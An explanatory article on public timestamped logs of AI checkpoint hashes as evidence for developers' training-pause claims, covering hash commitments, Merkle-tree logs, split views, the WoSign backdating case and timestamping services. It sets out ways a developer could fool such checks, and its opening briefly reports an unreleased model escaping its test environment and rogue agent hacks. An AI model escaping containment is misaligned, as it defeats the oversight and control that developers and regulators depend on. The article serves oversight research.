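# Public timestamped logs of AI checkpoint hashes

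## What does publishing a checkpoint's hash prove?

A public log of checkpoint hashes is a list that anyone can read, in which an AI developer records a short fingerprint of each saved version of a model soon after saving it. The fingerprint becomes useful later, when the developer shows someone the saved version and that person has to decide whether to believe its date.

Suppose a developer announces on 1 March that it has stopped training its largest model. In June a regulator asks for evidence, and the developer hands over its code, its list of training data and a series of saved models, the last dated 26 February. Could the developer have created these records in May and backdated them?

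A regulator can't tell from the files alone whether a developer has backdated them. Software sets a file's date from the machine's clock, and whoever controls the machine can reset the clock or edit the date. Paper and ink can reveal a forgery, but a digital copy made today can be identical to one made years ago. A developer that trained until 7 May could subtract seventy days from every date in its real records and hand over the result. Each saved model would still follow from the one before it, because the training really happened. A regulator who repeated part of the training could confirm that the records were otherwise accurate, but would not detect the false dates.

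Companies made announcements of roughly this kind in 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). News came in November that Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the delay would be "at least six weeks" (excerpted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These pauses were narrower than the full stop in the invented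 case, but an outsider who wanted to check them from company records would have the same trouble with dates.

### Training and the records it leaves

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights in many small steps. At each step, a computer runs the model on a new batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and take thousands or millions of steps, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training.

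A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves partway through training or at the end, often with whatever else the computer needs to resume. Common training methods keep running averages of past adjustments (the "optimizer state"), and the next step depends on them, so a developer that saved only the weights could not continue the run exactly. *SciCheck*, a framework for verifying that researchers carried out the training they report, has them save the weights, the optimizer state and the state of the process that randomly varies the training examples. One checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

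The training record is the full description of a run. Shavit calls it a training transcript and writes it as T = {M, D, W}. M is the information needed to repeat the run, such as the settings, the code and the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's "random" choices. D is the training data, batch by batch, in the order of use. W is the series of checkpoints. M and D determine the checkpoints almost completely, but low-level noise in the hardware makes two runs of the same record drift slowly apart.

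### Hashes, commitments and openings

A hash function computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing any part of the file gives an unrelated one.

Suppose a toy model has four weights, saved in a file that reads 0.12, −0.80, 0.33, 0.57, and the file's hash begins 9c41e07a. One more training step moves the third weight from 0.33 to 0.34, and the new file's hash begins 5be2d816. Nobody could tell from the two hashes that the files were nearly the same. These hashes are made up, but real ones behave this way. When Peter Todd announced the timestamping tool OpenTimestamps, he gave an example from Bitcoin in which changing the last byte of one transaction in a block changed the hash that covers all the block's transactions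 from one beginning 007ee445 to one beginning 87808e5a.

Publishing a checkpoint's hash commits the developer to one particular file without revealing the file. This works because of two properties.

Publishing a checkpoint's hash commits the developer to that file, a property cryptographers call binding. Other files with the same hash exist, because there are far more possible files than 256-bit hashes, but nobody can feasibly find one. The developer therefore cannot publish a hash in February and choose the file in May. The developer has an advantage over an outside forger because it can prepare both files before publishing, so it can use any two files with the same hash. For a sound hash function with an *n*-bit output, finding such a pair takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, compared with about 2ⁿ to match a given file. With SHA-256, finding a pair still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 3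 × 10³⁸, which is far out of reach.

The arithmetic assumes that nobody knows a shortcut, but people do know shortcuts for some older hash functions. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, once a standard choice, and The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* mentions newer attacks on several algorithms, including SHA-1. A log of SHA-1 hashes would therefore leave a verifier in some doubt about what the developer had committed to. SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, remained unbroken in April 2026, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

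The other property is hiding, which means that the hash does not reveal the file. Nobody knows how to run the function backwards, so a competitor can only guess at the contents, hash the guess and compare. This is hopeless for billions of weights but may work for a short file. If a competitor suspects that a settings file differs from a known one only in a single value, with twenty plausible candidates, they can test them all with twenty hashes. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing, and to keep the string so that the hash can be checked later.

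In the later step, called the opening, the developer produces the file, and a verifier hashes it and compares the result with the published string. Anthropic already does this with reports of software flaws, though not with checkpoints. Its researchers had found flaws that they could not responsibly describe until the affected projects had repaired them, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of the reports and promised to release the reports later. By 2 November 2026 the company's public ledger held 7,349 such hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a reader can check one by downloading the original document, computing its hash and looking for a match in the ledger. The instructions specify the document's exact format, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces between them, because the same content with different spacing would have a different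 hash.

A developer has to keep the original checkpoint file to show that it matches the published hash. Saving identical weights in another file format changes the hash, and so does repeating the training, because hardware noise alone slightly changes the weights. A verifier who repeats part of the training therefore uses the hash to identify the saved checkpoints, then compares their weights with the retrained ones, allowing for a small difference.

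A developer can reveal the files behind a hash privately. Few developers would publish the weights of their best model to prove a date. Shavit describes how the developer and the verifier could instead agree on a neutral computer cluster with no outside connection. The developer supplies the files, and the cluster hashes them, checks that they match the hashes the developer reported earlier, runs the verifier's tests and releases only a pass or fail verdict.

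### What a dated hash proves

Suppose now that the developer published the hash of its final checkpoint on 27 February, somewhere it could not alter the date. In June, the regulator hashes the checkpoint and gets the same string, which shows that this exact file existed by 27 February, since nobody could have made a file in May to match a hash already public in February. The trick of subtracting seventy days therefore fails, because the checkpoint from 7 May has no February entry and the developer cannot create one later.

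A dated hash proves only that the checkpoint existed by that date. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001), an internet standard for timestamping services, similarly describes a timestamp as evidence that "a datum existed before a particular time".

The date has to come from someone other than the developer. Each entry in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws has a "date committed", which comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it (Anthropic, 2026). That may do no harm when tracking software repairs, but such a date would be useless as evidence that a developer stopped training by 1 March, because the developer's word about dates is what is in dispute. The earliest date a sceptic can rely on is the day an independent party received or saw the hash.

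If the regulator finds no matching entry, nothing in the log supports the checkpoint's date, though the date may still be correct. A missing entry matters more if the developer had promised to log every checkpoint, because the developer must then explain whether it failed to log this one or the file didn't exist on that date.

### What a dated hash does not prove

Publishing a hash does not prove that the hashed file is a model. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their own commitments "could be empty". A developer can hash a photograph or random bytes, and the log entry will look like any other. Opening the commitment removes this doubt, since the verifier can then load the file and see whether it works as a model.

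Even a working model may not have come from the training that the developer describes. A developer could train on forbidden data, write a false account of the training, and hash the checkpoint and the account the same day. The timestamp would be correct even though the account was false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, a 2026 proposal for valuing training data, includes a ledger in which each entry's hash depends on all the entries before it, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. The paper states that this protects the integrity of the record but does not verify that the training was carried out correctly. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore adds a second kind of check, in which the verifier recomputes randomly chosen stretches of the training run.

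Todd points out that someone who knows in advance that a chat log will matter can timestamp two contradictory versions and later reveal whichever one is convenient. A developer could do the same with two training records or with decoy checkpoints.

The hash also doesn't show that the file was new. It sets a latest possible date for the file's creation but no earliest one, so the checkpoint logged on 27 February may have been on a disk since October. Proving that something is recent requires including information that nobody could have known earlier. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) illustrates this with a kidnapper who photographs a hostage holding that day's newspaper. A checkpoint hash alone includes no such information. A developer could therefore promise to pause from 1 March to 1 June, train in secret throughout, and then release the hashes one by one from 2 June,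 at the pace new training would have produced them. The dates in the log would all be correct, but nobody could tell from them that the developer had never paused.

A hash cannot show that no other model exists, which is its most serious limit when a developer claims to have stopped training. The developer in the opening example, which trained until 7 May, can hand over only its checkpoints up to 26 February. Every hash will match and every record will be genuine. Detecting the ten weeks of hidden training takes evidence from outside the log, such as traces of what the developer's chips were doing.

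### The suggestion of voluntary publication

Shavit saw this limit when suggesting in 2023 that companies publish hashed training records. The suggestion is a small part of a much larger design, in which chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, developers would have to produce a training record that accounts for each hash, and governments would track who owns the chips. Near the end, Shavit lists publication among the steps that could begin before any of this existed. Responsible companies could log and disclose hashed records of their large training runs, and help other companies verify them with simple tests.

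Shavit adds that this would not prove that the companies had trained no undisclosed models. Shavit claims only that it would show the process is technically feasible and build momentum towards an industry standard. Under voluntary publication, the developer decides which runs to disclose. In the full design, inspectors who find an unexplained hash on a chip can demand the record behind it, even if the developer never mentioned the run.

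Researchers have since built working versions of such records. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) keep a signed, append-only record of every training step. They tested it on models with 100 million to about 2 billion weights, and training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. The record is meant to let readers of research papers check which data went into a model, and it can support a claim that something, such as a given test question, was not in the training data. But it covers only the recorded run, so it can't show whether there was a second, unrecorded run on other machines.

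## How does an append-only public log work?

If a developer publishes a checkpoint's hash on its own website, it can change the page later and insist that it always read that way. A verifier needs a list kept by somebody else, where entries can be added but not changed or removed. Website security has had such lists since 2013 in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The system has helped expose a company that backdated its documents. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification of the system's second version, says the same mechanism could log any binary data, given some rule about what to accept.

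### Why website certificates go into public logs

A browser that connects to a bank has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server sends a certificate, a small file that links a cryptographic key to the bank's domain name. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a domain, signs the file. Browsers come with a list of authorities and accept certificates from any of them, so a single careless or compromised authority can vouch for an impostor of any website.

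In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. One would have worked for any site under Google's main domain, according to Encryption Consulting, a firm that sells certificate management. No public record listed the certificates authorities had issued, so Google had nowhere to look for ones it had not requested. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by Cloudflare, an internet company that runs some of today's logs, describes the break-in as the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency.

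Under the new system, an authority submits each certificate to several logs, usually just before issuing the final version. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt that gives the time of acceptance and commits the operator to adding the certificate to the log. The authority puts these receipts into the certificate. Browsers reject a certificate that has too few; Chrome requires two or three, depending on how long the certificate is valid. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, check the logs for certificates the owners didn't request.

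An authority can still issue a false certificate but will have difficulty hiding it. Browsers will reject the certificate if the authority leaves it out of the logs, and the domain owner can find it there if the authority logs it. The owner can then have the certificate cancelled and complain to the browser makers, who can stop trusting the authority altogether.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

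The log's operator might also cheat by deleting an embarrassing entry or inserting a new one among older ones. A reader could catch this by keeping a full copy of the log and comparing it with the current one, but certificate logs can hold billions of entries. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, allows the same check with a handful of hashes.

Suppose a log of checkpoint hashes has eight entries. The operator hashes each entry, which gives H1 to H8. It then joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so H1 and H2 give H12, where the digits show which entries the hash covers. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left.

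```
                     root
              /                \
         H1234                  H5678
        /     \                /     \
     H12       H34          H56       H78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
```

In symbols, with ‖ for joining two strings, the rule for an entry *d* and for a pair of hashes *x* and *y* is:

- entry: H(0x00 ‖ *d*)
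- pair: H(0x01 ‖ *x* ‖ *y*)

The extra byte at the front distinguishes the hash of an entry from the hash of two joined hashes. Without it, an operator could pass off the joined string H1 ‖ H2 as an entry, because the hash of that string is in the tree.

Changing any entry changes every hash above it in the tree, including the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the current time. This signed tree head is at most a few hundred bytes long and commits the operator to the whole log.

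Now suppose a developer says that entry 3 is the hash of its February checkpoint. The verifier has the entry and a signed tree head. It asks the operator for three hashes, H4, H12 and H5678, and then:

1. hashes entry 3 to get H3;
2. hashes H3 with H4 to get H34;
3. hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234;
4. hashes H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

A match proves that entry 3 is in the tree. To fake this inclusion proof for an entry that isn't there, the operator would have to find hashes that lead to the signed root, which would require breaking the hash function.

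A similar calculation proves that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the verifier saved a tree head when the log had six entries. The root then was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends H1234, H56 and H78. The verifier hashes H1234 with H56, which must give the old root. It then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678, which must give the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same as before and in the same order. If the operator had replaced entry 3 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and the operator could not send a single value for it that produced both the old root and the new one.

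These proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. An inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, in a log of a million entries, and about 30 hashes in a log of a billion. A consistency proof, which shows that a later tree extends an earlier one, has at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries, which is 21 for a million.

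### Receipts, merge delay and the logs of 2026

Under the original 2013 design, the operator immediately issues a receipt promising to add the entry within a limit called the maximum merge delay. The limit is usually 24 hours, though Laurie and colleagues deliberately leave the figure open in the second version. If the entry hasn't appeared by the deadline, the signed receipt is evidence that the operator misbehaved. Until the deadline, the receipt proves that the operator accepted the submission, but not that the public can see it.

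Busy logs came close to missing the deadline, and monitors that read them in bulk overloaded their databases. Operators then limited how fast anyone could read the logs, which, as Encryption Consulting observes, slowed down the monitoring that the logs exist to support. A newer design, the static log, publishes the tree as ordinary files of 256 entries each, which any web server can deliver. It also removes the merge delay. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that runs its own logs, explains that a static log returns receipts only after it has added a batch of submissions to the tree. The submitter waits slightly longer, but the receipt can state the entry's position in the log. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) requires these logs to have a merge delay of one minute or less, and one reader asked why the limit wasn't zero.

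The industry has largely moved to the static design. RFC 9162 formally replaced the 2013 specification, but browsers never adopted it, and static logs are based on the 2013 version. All three use the same tree arithmetic. *static-ct-api v1.1.0* (Ayer, 2026) announced the latest revision of the static specification in March. Let's Encrypt closed its older logs to new entries in November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026. Chrome at first required every certificate to also carry a receipt from an older log, in case the new software failed. *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) opened a debate in November about dropping that requirement.

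Since 15 June 2026, Chrome's rules have required certificate authorities to log every public website certificate before issuing it. DigiCert, a large authority, told customers who had turned logging off that it would have to turn logging back on.

For a checkpoint log, a delay of up to a day would rarely matter, and a static log would avoid it anyway. The date on an entry is a more serious concern, because the log's operator writes it and the specification doesn't require entries to be in chronological order. An operator working with a dishonest developer could add an entry in May and date it 27 February. But the entry would be missing from every tree head that outsiders had saved before May. A verifier should therefore ignore the entry's date and ask for an inclusion proof against a tree head that an independent party saved in February, or that a timestamping service dated then.

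### Split views and log witnesses

An operator can help the developer more effectively by keeping two versions of the log. In May it takes the log as it stood on 27 February, adds the missing entry, and rebuilds everything after it. It shows this second version only to the regulator and keeps showing the first to everyone else. When the regulator asks for an inclusion proof, it gets a valid one. If the regulator returns in June and asks whether the log has only grown since May, the consistency proof is also valid, because the operator has only added entries to each version since then.

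This is a split view, and the mathematics of a single tree can't reveal it. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade the auditing they describe by showing different readers inconsistent views. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedies to other documents.

The simplest remedy is for readers to compare the signed tree heads they receive. Suppose the regulator sends its tree head to a university that also follows the log. If the two heads give the same number of entries but different roots, the operator has signed two incompatible statements. If the heads are of different sizes, either party can ask the operator for a consistency proof between them, which the operator can't produce if they come from conflicting versions of the log. This check works only if someone who saw one version exchanges heads with someone who saw the other.

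Log witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator produces a new head, the operator sends the witness a consistency proof from the old one. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new head and stores it in place of the old one. If the proof fails, the witness refuses to sign and can publish the two heads. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

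The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest or offline. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers require four signatures. To maintain two versions of the log, the operator needs four signatures on each, or eight in all. An honest witness signs only one version, so at least three of the five must be willing to sign both. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, the operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* corrupt witnesses. If readers required only three of the five signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough. Requiring all five would give the best protection, but one witness's broken server could then hold up the log.

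A witness does little work because it stores only one tree head per log and checks a couple of dozen hashes each time, without reading the entries. It will therefore sign even if the entries are nonsense, as long as entries have only been added. If it also records when it signed each head, it gives verifiers the independent date they need.

### How WoSign's false dates came to light

In 2016 investigators caught a certificate authority backdating certificates, and their strongest evidence came from the logs. Industry rules had banned new certificates signed with SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date written in each certificate. The issuing authority chose that date, so it could keep selling SHA-1 certificates by dating them to December 2015.

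WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had done this. Mozilla's investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, identifies 62 suspicious certificates, all with a start date of Sunday, 20 December 2015, Chinese time. WoSign's other certificates of the same type almost always dated from working hours on working days, with a visible dip at lunch, but these were spread across all 24 hours. It looked as if software had changed the date but not the time of day.

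Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a running list of the company's failings, reports that six of the 62 also contained receipts from public logs. One certificate with a start date of 20 December had a receipt from 18 January. An authority has to obtain the receipt before it can sign the certificate that contains it, so WoSign can't have signed that certificate before 18 January. Three of the six had receipts from January, after the ban. The other three had receipts from 31 December, which proved that WoSign had backdated the certificates but not that it had broken the rule. In all six, the receipt was dated at least ten days after the certificate's start date. WoSign had issued 898 certificates with embedded receipts, and Mozilla found no others with a gap of more than 51 hours.

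The receipt inside the certificate showed that the certificate was no older than the receipt. A log entry alone doesn't show how old the logged item could be.

The investigators ran into this difference with a certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company. StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had quietly bought, had issued it with the same start date of 20 December. It first appeared in a log on 8 June 2016, one day after Tyro's previous SHA-1 certificate expired. The late entry was suspicious but did not prove backdating, since a company could have bought a certificate in December and not used it until June. Mozilla had to rely on circumstantial evidence. StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade on 20 December, and the certificate mixed technical features of StartCom's old and new systems in a way that almost no other StartCom certificate did.

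At the time, Chrome required receipts only for a premium type of certificate, so only six certificates contained them and the log evidence did not cover the rest.

WoSign first denied the allegation and later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to PKI Consortium (2016), an industry association. Google (2016) concluded that the company had acted knowingly, to get around browser restrictions. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject any certificate from either company whose start date was after 21 October 2016. The companies still chose that date themselves, so Mozilla warned that it would permanently withdraw trust from everything they had issued if anyone discovered more backdating.

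A checkpoint log could use receipts in the same way. Each time a developer logged a checkpoint, it could include the previous checkpoint's receipt in the file it hashed, so nobody could have assembled that file before the earlier receipt existed. The weights inside might still be months old, however, because training doesn't have to wait for a receipt. WoSign's receipts worked because the signature's date was what mattered, and the receipt had to exist before the signature.

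### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

A public log exposes a problem only if someone reads it. Cloudflare runs a free public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests in which someone had entered the wrong address. The certificates went into the public logs, where anyone could have found them. A post on the discussion site Hacker News drew attention to the problem on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first certificate and six days after it issued the last.

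Cloudflare was as well placed as almost any company to notice the problem. It operates certificate logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about false certificates for their domains. But the service didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also owned so many domains that it received too many alerts to review by hand, so it hadn't turned alerts on for all of them. When outsiders reported the problem through its official channel, staff misfiled the report twice.

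Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, and Microsoft's was the only major browser that trusted Fina. Cloudflare still called the detection lucky. Most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't check for log receipts, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked on devices that trusted Fina.

### Who would recognise a false checkpoint hash?

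Cloudflare knew the twelve certificates were wrong as soon as someone pointed them out, because it had never asked for them. Certificate Transparency depends on domain owners recognizing false certificates in this way. Every entry names a domain, whose owner knows which certificates are genuine and suffers if a false one is in use.

An entry in a checkpoint log would name a developer, but only that developer, who is the party under suspicion, could tell whether the hash came from a real checkpoint.

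This also limits what can be learned from existing proposals to log AI models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) suggests that publishers of freely downloadable models sign them and record the signatures in a public log. A publisher can then watch for signatures it never made, much as a domain owner watches for certificates, which protects users against impostors and tampered downloads. This scheme relies on an honest publisher who wants to catch the attacker. A checkpoint log has to work even when the publisher might be lying, and a lying publisher will not report its own false entries.

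A website has to show its certificate to every visitor, so browsers can compare the certificates they receive with the logs. Hardenize, a security company, describes how this auditing can uncover fraudulent certificates. But a developer can save a checkpoint, train it further and use it inside the company without any outsider seeing it.

Outsiders could still do some useful monitoring without seeing any files. If a developer has promised an entry every six hours and two days go by without one, a monitor can ask why that same week, while the people involved still remember and the machines still hold their records. A monitor can also spot the same hash logged twice, or new entries for a training run the developer says has ended. These checks cover timing and bookkeeping, but only an opening can show whether the hashes stand for real checkpoints. Somebody with access to the files, such as an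 inspector bound to secrecy, would have to pick entries and demand the files behind them. The domain owner's job would therefore be split between the monitor and whoever has access to the files, since neither could do all of it from the public log alone.

### Who could run the log, and who could enforce it?

Running a checkpoint log would be easy compared with running a certificate log. If ten developers each logged one checkpoint an hour, they would add 87,600 entries a year. The hashes would take up less than 3 megabytes, and an inclusion proof would need 17 hashes. Any newspaper or university department could keep a full copy and recompute the root. It would still have to compare tree heads with others, because a full copy of the wrong version would also pass that check.

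Organisations that already run certificate logs have the software and the experience, but some have a conflict of interest. Google, for example, runs logs and also trains some of the most capable models. A government AI institute or a national standards laboratory would be more neutral at home, but perhaps not to a foreign rival. As with certificates, it makes sense to use more than one log. Mozilla proposed that WoSign could return only if it logged every certificate to at least two logs that it did not control, one run by Google and one by someone else. A checkpoint scheme could likewise require one log with no ties to the developer, its investors or the company that rents it chips. The operators would also need to decide who may submit entries. Certificate logs avoid floods of junk by accepting only certificates that trace back to a recognised authority, and a checkpoint log could accept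 only entries signed with a registered developer's key.

Rival developers and governments that distrust one another would make good witnesses, because each has a reason to expose a log that favours someone else. Witnesses see only tree heads and consistency proofs, so they learn nothing about anyone's weights. Developers who log their checkpoints would reveal a little more, because the public log would show when and how often each of them saved checkpoints. They could reduce this by logging at fixed times whether or not they were training, but a monitor could then learn much less from the timing.

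Enforcement is the hardest part to copy for AI checkpoints, because a model works equally well whether or not its checkpoints are in a log. Browser makers police both the logs and the certificate authorities. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that checks each log's availability, its entries and the consistency of its tree in near real time, with engineers on rotation who aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Browser makers have power because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it. Mozilla and Google could threaten WoSign's whole business by changing a list in their software.

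Regulators and large customers could supply some of the missing pressure on developers to log hashes promptly and completely. A regulator could accept a training record as evidence only if the hashes reached the log within a day of the checkpoints' creation. This rule would be easy to apply, but it would affect only developers that needed the regulator to accept their records. Large customers, including governments, could refuse to buy a model without a complete log history, though this would not cover models that developers keep for their own use.

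Cloud companies could go further, because they own the machines on which many developers train. A cloud company could hash each checkpoint as it is saved, submit the hash to the log, and suspend any job whose entries stopped arriving. The developer would then no longer choose what to log, at least for checkpoints saved to the cloud company's own storage. This would not cover developers with their own data centres, for whom the nearest equivalent is Shavit's full design, in which chips record the hashes. No such chips are in general use, so for now these developers would log their checkpoints only because they had promised to or because a law required it.

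## How do timestamping services fix a date?

A log's tree head needs an independent date, which a timestamping service can supply. One stamp on the tree head dates everything in the tree, so a checkpoint log wouldn't need a separate stamp for each entry.

### A signature and a clock

In the simplest design, a company or public body signs the hash together with the time on its clock. RFC 3161, the standard by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), sets out the exchange between a customer and this "time-stamping authority". For a developer with a checkpoint hash, it would go as follows:

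1. The developer sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and usually a nonce, a large random number that it has not used before.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the hash in any other way.
3. The authority puts the hash, the nonce, the time and a serial number into a small file called a token. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
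4. The developer checks the signature and makes sure that the token contains the hash and nonce it sent. An old reply that someone had replayed would have the wrong nonce.

The timestamp token doesn't include the developer's name, so it shows only that somebody had the hash at the stated time, which is enough to date the checkpoint.

The token gives the time in UTC, to the second or finer, and can include a margin of error. If the time is 12:00:00 and the margin is one second, the authority made the token between 11:59:59 and 12:00:01. Keyfactor's *Time Requirements*, a software manual, quotes European standards that require authorities to support an accuracy of one second and to log every loss of synchronisation with UTC.

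The verifier has to trust the authority. A dishonest authority can sign a February date in May, and nothing in the token will show that the date is false. A slow clock can also produce a date that is too early. Customers are supposed to check the reply, but a developer that wants an early date has no reason to report the error. A fast clock does less harm, because the file did exist by the later date.

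Anyone who steals the authority's key can also backdate anything. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including those from before the theft. The authority's own records may help separate genuine tokens from false ones. A developer can protect itself in advance by getting tokens from two authorities.

Under European Union law, courts presume that the date on a "qualified" time stamp is accurate, so anyone who disputes it needs evidence. Courts can't reject other electronic time stamps merely for being electronic or unqualified, but the presumption doesn't cover them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists standards that providers can follow to show that they comply with the requirements for qualified stamps. A provider that follows them keeps its signing key in certified secure hardware,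 scans its network for vulnerabilities every quarter and has a penetration test every year. These precautions make theft and carelessness less likely, but they would do less to reassure a foreign government that suspected the provider of helping a local AI company.

### Linked stamps and the newspaper

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, tried to design a service that couldn't lie about dates even if it wanted to. Their main idea was to include in each certificate some information from the one before. The certificate for request number *n* is:

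- Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)
- Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here t is the time, ID identifies the client, y is the hash the client submitted, and L is the link to the previous certificate. The service signs Cₙ and sends it to the client. When the next request arrives, the service tells this client who made that request.

Suppose a hospital makes request 499, a developer makes request 500 and a law firm makes request 501. A verifier who suspects the developer and the service of colluding can ask the law firm for its certificate, which must contain the developer's hash. The verifier can keep checking certificates in either direction, forward from client 502 or back from the hospital. To backdate a new checkpoint, the service would have to insert the checkpoint's hash into a certificate that the law firm already holds. The service can't postdate a document either, because the certificate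 would have to contain requests that haven't arrived yet.

Haber and Stornetta thought that the only remaining fraud was to invent a chain of stamps long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Mike Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes an easier one. The developer first has meaningless documents stamped at regular intervals. Suppose one of these requests came directly after the hospital's on 27 February, so the hospital's records correctly name the developer as the next client. In May, the service issues a certificate for a new checkpoint, dates it to February and links it to the hospital's certificate. It then links new, genuine requests to the false certificate. A challenger who checks in either direction will find real clients with valid certificates. The jump from February to May might look odd, but the scheme's rules allow it.

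A timestamping service that links hashes in a chain can maintain two branches of it, much as a log operator can present a split view. Publishing the chain's latest hash prevents this. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested combining many hashes in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm.

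The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with that week's hash circled in *The New York Times*. Surety's *Our Technology* describes a system in which each new value depends on every hash the company has received so far, and the newspaper prints one value a week. A customer could check a stamp against the printed value even if Surety had closed.

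Surety could not add a new checkpoint under a hash that the newspaper had already printed, but it could backdate one within the current week, before the next printing. A verifier who doesn't trust the company should therefore use the newspaper's date and ignore the more precise time in the stamp. Using the newspaper's date also limits the error from a wrong clock. A stolen signing key would be of little use, because the thief could sign a false certificate but could not link it to the printed hash.

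Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The document's hash selects *k* members of a large group at random, and each signs the hash with the current time. If a fraction ε of the members are dishonest, a forger would have to try, on average, about ε⁻ᵏ different files to find one that selects only accomplices. With half the group dishonest and 60 signatures required, that is about 10¹⁸ files. A checkpoint log could choose its witnesses this way, but it would need a much larger group than the handful that logs usually rely on.

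### Anchoring in Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency that records payments in a public chain of blocks, with copies on computers around the world. Participants called miners compete to add the next block by computing enormous numbers of hashes, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so anyone replacing an old block would have to redo the work for every block since.

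OpenTimestamps uses this chain in place of the newspaper. Each Bitcoin transaction costs money, so the tool combines many files into one:

1. A server gathers all the hashes that arrive within one second into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a "calendar" server.
2. The calendar server promises to have the root recorded in Bitcoin, and the developer receives an incomplete stamp about a second after asking.
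3. The calendar server combines many such roots into another tree and puts the top hash into a single transaction. Confirmation takes a few hours.
4. The developer downloads the hashes that connect its file to the block and keeps them. Anyone with a copy of the Bitcoin chain can then repeat the calculation.

A single transaction can cover any number of files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped 750 million of the archive's files. Dozens of companies were using OpenTimestamps by November 2025, according to slides from the conference SFSCON (2025).

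The verifier has to trust that most of Bitcoin's mining power is honest, because miners write the time in each block, but doesn't have to trust the servers. The servers have no key that a thief could use to sign false dates. As Todd explains, the worst they can do is go offline before the developer has downloaded the rest of its proof, and the tool uses two calendar servers by default to reduce that risk.

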